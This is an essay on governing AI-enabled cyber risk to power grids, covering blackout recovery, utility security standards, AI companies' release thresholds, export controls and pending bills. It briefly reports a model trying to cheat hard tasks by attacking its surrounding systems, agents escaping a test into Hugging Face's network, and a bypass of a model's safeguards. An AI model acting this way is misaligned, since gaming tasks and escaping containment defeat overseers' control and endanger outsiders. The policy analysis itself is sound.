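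In theory, lawsuits could make the responsible companies pay. Kunreuther and Heal doubted that this would work when the cause of a loss is hard to trace. Their example was the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. The bomb had passed through several airports, and forensic experts took many months to trace its origin. The Iberian blackout has raised the same difficulty. The energy companies Repsol and Moeve announced claims of €175 million and €50 million. Insurers also wanted to recover their payments but had trouble working out whom to sue. Repsol is also one of the companies that the CNMC is investigating.

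Insurance does not solve the problem either, because an insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. A company therefore gets no discount for protecting its neighbours. An insurer that covered every company would have a reason to offer that discount, but it would need to be a monopoly or a public scheme.

A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the protection and letting customers pay for it. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more conventional power stations running to steady the grid. It put the cost at €666 million by April 2026, which Nació Digital reported was about 4 cents a day for a typical customer on the regulated tariff. Nobody knows how many blackouts this has prevented, but the price suggests that customers can afford much more protection than any single company would have bought.

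AI companies have the same mismatch between private and public losses. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients harmed may never have been customers of the company that made the model. Harm to outsiders is an equally strong reason to regulate grids and AI products.

### No recall and no full rehearsal

To restart a grid after a total blackout, operators first need power stations that can start without outside electricity. Spain had a plan for this, but *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reported in October 2026 that nobody had comprehensively tested the process. On the day of the blackout, some of the stations in the plan were unavailable, and operators had to use others.

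Testers can run an AI model on a cyber range, watch it fail and start again an hour later without harming anyone, but a complete test of a country's power system would mean deliberately causing a national blackout. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the conditions that AI security research often ignores when it deals with infrastructure.

Engineers can still learn a lot without a full test. They can start one power station in isolation, simulate a collapse and rehearse decisions with the people who would have to make them. The CNMC described the Spanish recovery as "swift and effective", and the last customers had power again after about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The recovery plan therefore worked fairly well, although it was untested and missing some power stations.

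It might have worked less well against an attacker, who could choose which stations were missing. Testing parts separately also has limits. INL cites laboratory tests of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The inverters had passed an industry certification but failed nine out of ten cyber security test cases. Even a better certificate would only describe a device as it was on the day of the test, before years of updates and new connections.

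Power equipment cannot be withdrawn all at once as an AI product can, and this difference is more lasting. Anthropic could suspend two of its models for all its defence partners in a day. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in a relay used at hundreds of substations, disconnecting every affected substation could cause the blackout they were trying to prevent. They would have to repair the relays a few at a time while the rest kept working.

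### Few disasters to learn from

No cyberattack has caused a power outage in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such an outage were 5 per cent a year, the chance of going 20 years without one would be better than one in three. Even if the annual chance were 14 per cent, the chance of 20 years without an outage would be 5 per cent.

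AI also makes the old record less useful. If Mythos Preview and its successors changed the threat, only the period since April 2026 is evidence of the current risk. Even if that risk had risen to 50 per cent a year, eight months without an incident would be more likely than not.

Frequent accidents are easier to learn from. South Korea had 23 fires at battery storage sites between June 2018 and January 2019, and INL reports that they led to major changes in safety codes. Large blackouts happen too rarely for this, and a new one may differ from those planners prepared for. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the Iberian collapse the first of its kind. Automatic load shedding could not stop it because voltage was already too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further.

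Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Grid operators can learn how cascades spread by studying storms and equipment faults, because the physics is the same as in a cyberattack. Data on smaller attacks are poor partly because, as CSIS notes, governments' central records rely on victims to report attacks, which leads to a serious undercount. Regulators could fix much of this by making reporting mandatory.

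Better reporting would not show how a coordinated attack on many utilities would unfold. GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021) found that even for local distribution systems, the scale of the potential damage was "not well understood". AI companies also lack data on real use when a model is new, but they can run the model thousands of times before release. Researchers can repeat a grid attack that many times only in a simulation.

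### Borders and offensive tools

A regulator in Madrid can fine a Spanish power company, but not a hacker in another country or the foreign developer of a downloadable model. Governments could try to agree on limits, as they have for some weapons, but that would be difficult because many want the same tools themselves.

In January 2026, US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela during the operation to capture its president, Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS. A government that wants this ability has a reason to keep some software flaws secret. But utilities at home may use the same software, and a secret flaw can leak, as the NSA's did before the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

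A country can improve its own defences without a treaty, however. For example, it can order its utilities to change default passwords, which stops foreign attackers as well as local ones. Neighbours that share a grid also cooperate, as three countries do through NERC's standards. That cooperation is easier because neither side gains from the other's accidents. Rivals may gain from each other's weaknesses, so agreements on attacks will probably be harder to reach than agreements on maintenance.

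### Planes, banks and downloadable models

Aviation and banking also have many owners, and one organisation's failure can harm others and leave the public with much of the loss, yet both have strong regulators. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' own association could have made baggage screening a condition of accepting transferred bags, but governments ended up requiring it. Congress authorised mandatory reliability rules for US grids in 2005. Systems with divided ownership can therefore be governed, but problems arise where a regulator's authority ends at a boundary that electricity or an intruder can cross.

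An aviation regulator can ground planes while engineers look for a fault, which strands passengers but keeps the planes safe. A grid regulator has no equivalent option, because cutting off the electricity would cause the harm the regulator wants to avoid.

Banks are a closer match to power grids, because an economy can't do without payments for long and a failing bank can bring down others. But a central bank can lend a solvent bank money within hours. Nobody can produce a large transformer that quickly, or supply power to a city whose lines are out of service. The need to keep a grid running while repairing it is therefore the strongest of the six reasons, and it distinguishes grids in both comparisons.

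The other reasons are less distinctive. Dependence on connected parties is a serious problem where utilities share software or trust each other's networks, but separating their systems better can reduce it. The shortage of data is hard to overcome only for the largest attacks. AI products are also hard to govern because of losses that fall on outsiders, foreign attackers, and governments' interest in offensive tools.

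A power system is harder to govern than a closed AI model, but probably easier to govern than an open-weight one. Anthropic can easily withdraw Mythos Preview because it keeps the weights, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model or trace everyone who has a copy. The authorities know who owns a grid, inspectors can visit its equipment, and its owners have licences or revenues to lose.

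## Where rules can take hold in models, utilities and governments

Power systems are probably easier to govern than open-weight models, which is a reason to focus regulation on utilities. But a utility may need years to replace its equipment, while an AI company can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon. Governments have some power over both utilities and AI companies, and only governments can hold other governments to account. People who disagree about the danger therefore also disagree about where to intervene.

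### What triggers an AI company's safeguards

Large AI companies publish frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to start from a threat model, a detailed account of how someone could cause serious harm. A company picks a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and works out who would attack, which weaknesses they would use and what steps they would take. It then identifies the steps where most attackers fail today and concentrates its tests and safeguards on those.

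The hardest steps in causing a blackout are probably crossing from the office network to the controls, choosing the right breakers and stopping operators from closing them again. The thresholds that companies had adopted by February 2026 mostly concern earlier steps.

| Company | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
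| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta (first of three) | Breaking into a well-protected company network automatically, from start to finish |

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. If Meta had built GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's success on AISI's Zero Energy range might have crossed Meta's threshold. But Meta could have argued that a network with a misconfigured router and a disabled Windows protection was not well protected. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as best practice in security, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

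It also points out that the frameworks concentrate on people with little skill and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups. This focus fits the view that widespread disruption is near, because criminals with little expertise would cause much of it. It fits less well with the sceptics' worst case, a blackout that only a few states could cause, although those states may not need AI's help.

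### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI calls its highest cyber threshold "Critical". A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

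The evidence for the rating came from tests on ordinary software. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, that nobody had planted. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI described no test on industrial controllers, so the rating gives a utility good reason to worry about its Windows computers but is only indirect evidence of a risk to its relays.

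OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened four kinds of protection.

- **Refusals.** In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- **Monitoring.** Other software checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.
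- **Training.** OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.
- **Vetted access.** A small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions first. Approved defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent protects much better against one request than against many. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account after the first few. How quickly the company notices repeated attempts may therefore matter more than the refusal rate.

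OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it reported and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It has a commercial interest in releasing its models, although it delayed one and publicly gave it the worst rating on its scale. In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes outside safety audits, but the accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the company is better than none, but has less freedom to object than a public inspector.

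### When the US government restricted two models

Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

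The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, starting with ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. About 100 regained access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring both models the next day, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported. In return, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why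 the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

The episode shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn within hours, but that this power is crude. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign attackers, and it also cut off American defenders for two weeks.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which normally applies to goods, software and technical information. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that three earlier department opinions did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote use, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order.

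Ten days earlier, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and it rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. American policy in June therefore ranged from a voluntary preview to a worldwide ban, with no settled procedure in between.

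The European Union has clearer powers on paper. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties also apply to foreign developers who offer such models in the EU, and to open-weight models, though no order can delete the copies that people already have.

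A company can also lose control of a model's abilities without publishing the model. Someone may steal the weights, or use a method called distillation, which copies much of what the model can do by training another model on its answers. Meserole told Congress that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that protecting infrastructure will not work unless governments also address distillation.

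Restrictions on models therefore mainly give utilities more time to strengthen their defences. They matter most to people who think AI can favour defenders, but they achieve little if utilities do not use that time.

### What North American utilities have to do

NERC's mandatory cyber security standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), sort the computer systems that run the bulk power system by how much harm their loss could do. Systems at the largest control centres are high-impact. Medium-impact systems include those at power stations of at least 1,500 megawatts, at substations of 500 kilovolts or more, and at some smaller sites that the grid particularly depends on. All other systems that the standards cover are low-impact.

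Owners of high- and medium-impact systems have to vet and train staff, control every connection into a protected network, manage patches, record changes and keep recovery plans. The much shorter list for low-impact systems covers staff awareness, physical and electronic access, incident response, portable devices and, since April 2026, remote access by suppliers. The standards set no patching deadline for low-impact systems and do not cover local distribution networks.

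The tiers are vulnerable to the kind of attack GAO warned about, in which many sites that each fall just below a threshold are hit. Thirteen power stations of 1,400 MW each have a combined capacity of 18,200 MW, slightly more than the attackers destroy in the Lloyd's scenario. All 13 could be low-impact unless the grid depended on them for some other reason. In a small case in 2019, an attack made the internet-facing firewalls of the renewable energy company sPower restart repeatedly. No customers lost power, but Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that the attack interrupted communications for more than 12 hours and left operators unable to see 500 MW of generation across three states.

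Even where the standards are strict, a utility can follow them and remain exposed. It must check for new patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days it must install each relevant patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way. The second option accommodates long waits between planned outages, but it also lets a utility fully comply 70 days after a patch appears without having changed anything on the device. An auditor can easily confirm that a plan exists, but finding out whether an intruder could get round its measures takes much more work.

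The standards also change slowly. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, FERC ordered NERC to write a rule on detecting intruders already inside a protected network. FERC approved the rule in June 2025. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other sites until 2030. Industry committees draft and vote on the standards, which takes time but makes rules less likely to damage equipment or cause outages. The delay was worth accepting when threats changed over decades, but it is harder to justify when AI models improve as quickly as they did in 2026.

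People who doubt that a catastrophic attack is likely still have good reason to favour utility rules, because separate networks, working relays and practised recovery help against any attacker, including a state that can attack without AI. Someone who expects a wave of attacks in 2027 may agree with every requirement but think the timetable is too slow to help.

### European rules for utilities and their AI

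NIS2, the EU's general cyber security law for important services, usually applies to energy companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It can also cover smaller companies, such as the only provider of an essential service. Managers must approve and oversee security measures, which must include supplier security and plans for keeping services running. For the most important companies, national laws must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 sets no fixed deadline for installing a patch.

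The EU's electricity cyber security code is more specialised. It classifies companies by how much an attack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries, rather than by voltage or number of employees. "High-impact" companies need a minimum set of protections, and "critical-impact" companies need more advanced ones. This works better for a small company that remotely controls thousands of solar panels but might fall below a size threshold. The system won't work fully until the authorities agree on methods and complete several layers of risk assessment.

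The AI Act is the main European law addressing the risk that utilities will rely on flawed AI. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Such a system directly protects people or equipment, for example by monitoring water pressure. The supplier of the system must assess its risks, keep records, make it accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee it.

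The definition leaves out a lot. A tool used only for cyber security does not count, so a defensive AI agent with access to a control network could fall outside these rules. A program that forecasts demand probably falls outside them too. The control-room assistant in the example by Thapa and colleagues might as well, if its supplier sold it only as a source of advice.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU institutions negotiated a delay that moves the date to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on the market are mostly exempt until their makers change them significantly. Utilities keep operational technology for so long that some tools could stay outside the rules into the 2040s.

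### Reporting and emergencies

Governments can't warn other utilities about an attack they have not heard of, so many rules set a deadline for reporting one.

| Rule | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Owners of high- and medium-impact systems | 1 hour |
| EU electricity code | High- and critical-impact companies | 4 hours |
| NIS2 | Companies the law covers | 24 hours |
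| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers of AI involved in a serious disruption of infrastructure | 2 days |
| US incident reporting law of 2022 | Infrastructure companies, once CISA's final rule takes effect | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | AI companies | 15 days |

This can take years. Congress passed the American law in 2022, and CISA's target date for the final rule has slipped from October 2025 to May 2026.

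None of these rules requires an AI company to warn a utility when the company notices a customer using a model to study that utility's controls. Such a warning could be more useful than a report after the attack, but for now it is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's six member companies have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with each other, and many developers have voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole wants governments to connect these channels to the existing sharing centres for electricity, water and other industries, and to give clear guidance on what rivals may tell each other under antitrust and export law.

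Even then, small utilities may not receive the warnings. CSIS reports that funding cuts have led some information-sharing centres to charge membership fees. A separate government service that distributes technical details of attacks is still free, but companies' participation has varied.

CISA lacks authority over other agencies in an emergency. To make up for this, CSIS proposes an operations centre where officials from CISA, the energy department, the FBI, the armed forces and local government would work in person, because an attack might disrupt the phones and networks they would otherwise use. The government does have strong power over electricity companies if the president declares a grid security emergency, when the energy secretary can order them to take specific steps to protect or restore the grid. This power helps once an attack is under way or imminent, but it is poorly suited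 to making hundreds of small utilities replace old equipment in an ordinary year.

### Three bills about AI companies

As of early December 2026, Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors introduced it in July as a bipartisan bill, but Representative Lori Trahan has since reworked it without a commitment from her Republican co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems. As of 26 November, Trahan had published a summary of the changes but no new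 bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. This liability would matter if an agent got out of a test and into a utility's network, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's. It might not help a utility if a criminal deliberately used the same model to attack it.

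None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, gives a utility anything to do. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, named critical infrastructure among the things that unchecked AI threatens (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but the bill would protect it only indirectly, by stopping or delaying a dangerous model. SAFE comes closest to addressing infrastructure risk through its liability rule and an emergency power to halt models, which would begin almost at once. Most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be July 2028 even if the bill became law in January 2027. If Haigh is right, open-weight models will have caught up with the two Astra models by then.

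Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will have a majority in both chambers.

Narrower bills also have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it excludes incidents that occur in structured tests, and the Hugging Face attack began in one. If a company offers a model to others, the Act covers it only if the model earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which a free open-weight model might never do.

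### Promises not to attack power systems

Governments have already promised not to attack each other's infrastructure in peacetime. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms. One is that a state should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break its obligations under international law. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and another in Kyiv a year later.

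UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, but several governments have apparently ignored them since. France blames Iran for the attack that reached small French hydroelectric plants, and the United States reportedly cut power in Venezuela. The norm also has a large gap. It covers only damage and disruption, so a group like Volt Typhoon that enters a network and waits has arguably not broken it.

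In wartime, binding law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target. Agreements to limit physical attacks have not lasted well. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine accepted a 30-day halt to strikes on energy facilities, and each soon accused the other of breaking it. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in 2024 for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's grid, but the strikes continued.

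This record supports the sceptics' view that fear of retaliation protects large grids more than promises do. The norms still help somewhat by giving a victim's allies an agreed reason to impose sanctions. They have no effect on a criminal gang unless the country where its members live is willing to arrest them.

### One flaw in 10,000 controllers

A hypothetical case shows how these measures work together. On 1 January, an American company's restricted model finds a serious flaw in a controller that utilities have installed at 10,000 sites. Open-weight models will be able to find the same flaw by 1 July.

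The AI company can keep the model restricted, tell the controller's supplier about the flaw and block users who ask for help attacking the device. The supplier publishes a patch on 1 April. Attackers can then use the patch to find the flaw, and weaker open-weight models may already be good enough for that. The six-month head start could therefore end after three months.

Under NERC's rules, owners of high- and medium-impact systems have until about 10 June to install the patch or write a plan. The table shows a plausible result on 1 July.

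| Controllers | Number | American patching rule | Patched | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- and medium-impact sites, still in support | 2,000 | Patch or plan within 70 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-impact and distribution sites, still in support | 5,000 | No federal deadline | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Out of support | 3,000 | No patch exists | 0 | 3,000 |

Three-quarters of the controllers still have the flaw, even though everyone may have obeyed the law. European rules would only partly help. NIS2 would require larger utilities to manage the risk, but it sets no deadline. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required suppliers since September 2026 to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, which would be too late for the first victims. From December 2027 suppliers will also have to provide security updates for new products, normally for at least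 five years, but this requirement won't cover the 3,000 old controllers.

Governments could make better use of the first three months. In January, CISA could tell utilities to take this controller off the internet without explaining why. Such a warning might leak and would give attackers a hint, but the patch reveals far more. CISA could also search for exposed devices and contact their owners, though it could not compel most of them to act. None of the three bills would change that, and blocking the American model in January would only have prevented defenders from learning about the flaw.

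The largest gap is the 6,500 controllers that are out of support or have no federal deadline. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues note that older grid equipment often cannot run encryption, so the owner would have to replace it or put a separate firewall in front of it. Suppose 400 of the 6,500 are directly reachable from the internet. Disconnecting those would remove the easiest targets for anyone who downloads a capable model in July, though the other 94 per cent would be as flawed as before.

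A simple rule could require any owner, however small, to disconnect or isolate a controller with a known flaw that the owner cannot patch within a few weeks. Public money would pay for the work at utilities that cannot afford it. The rule would not stop an intruder who came in through the office network, but it would apply regardless of which model found the flaw or who could download that model. In the United States, either Congress or the states would have to create this duty for local distribution networks.
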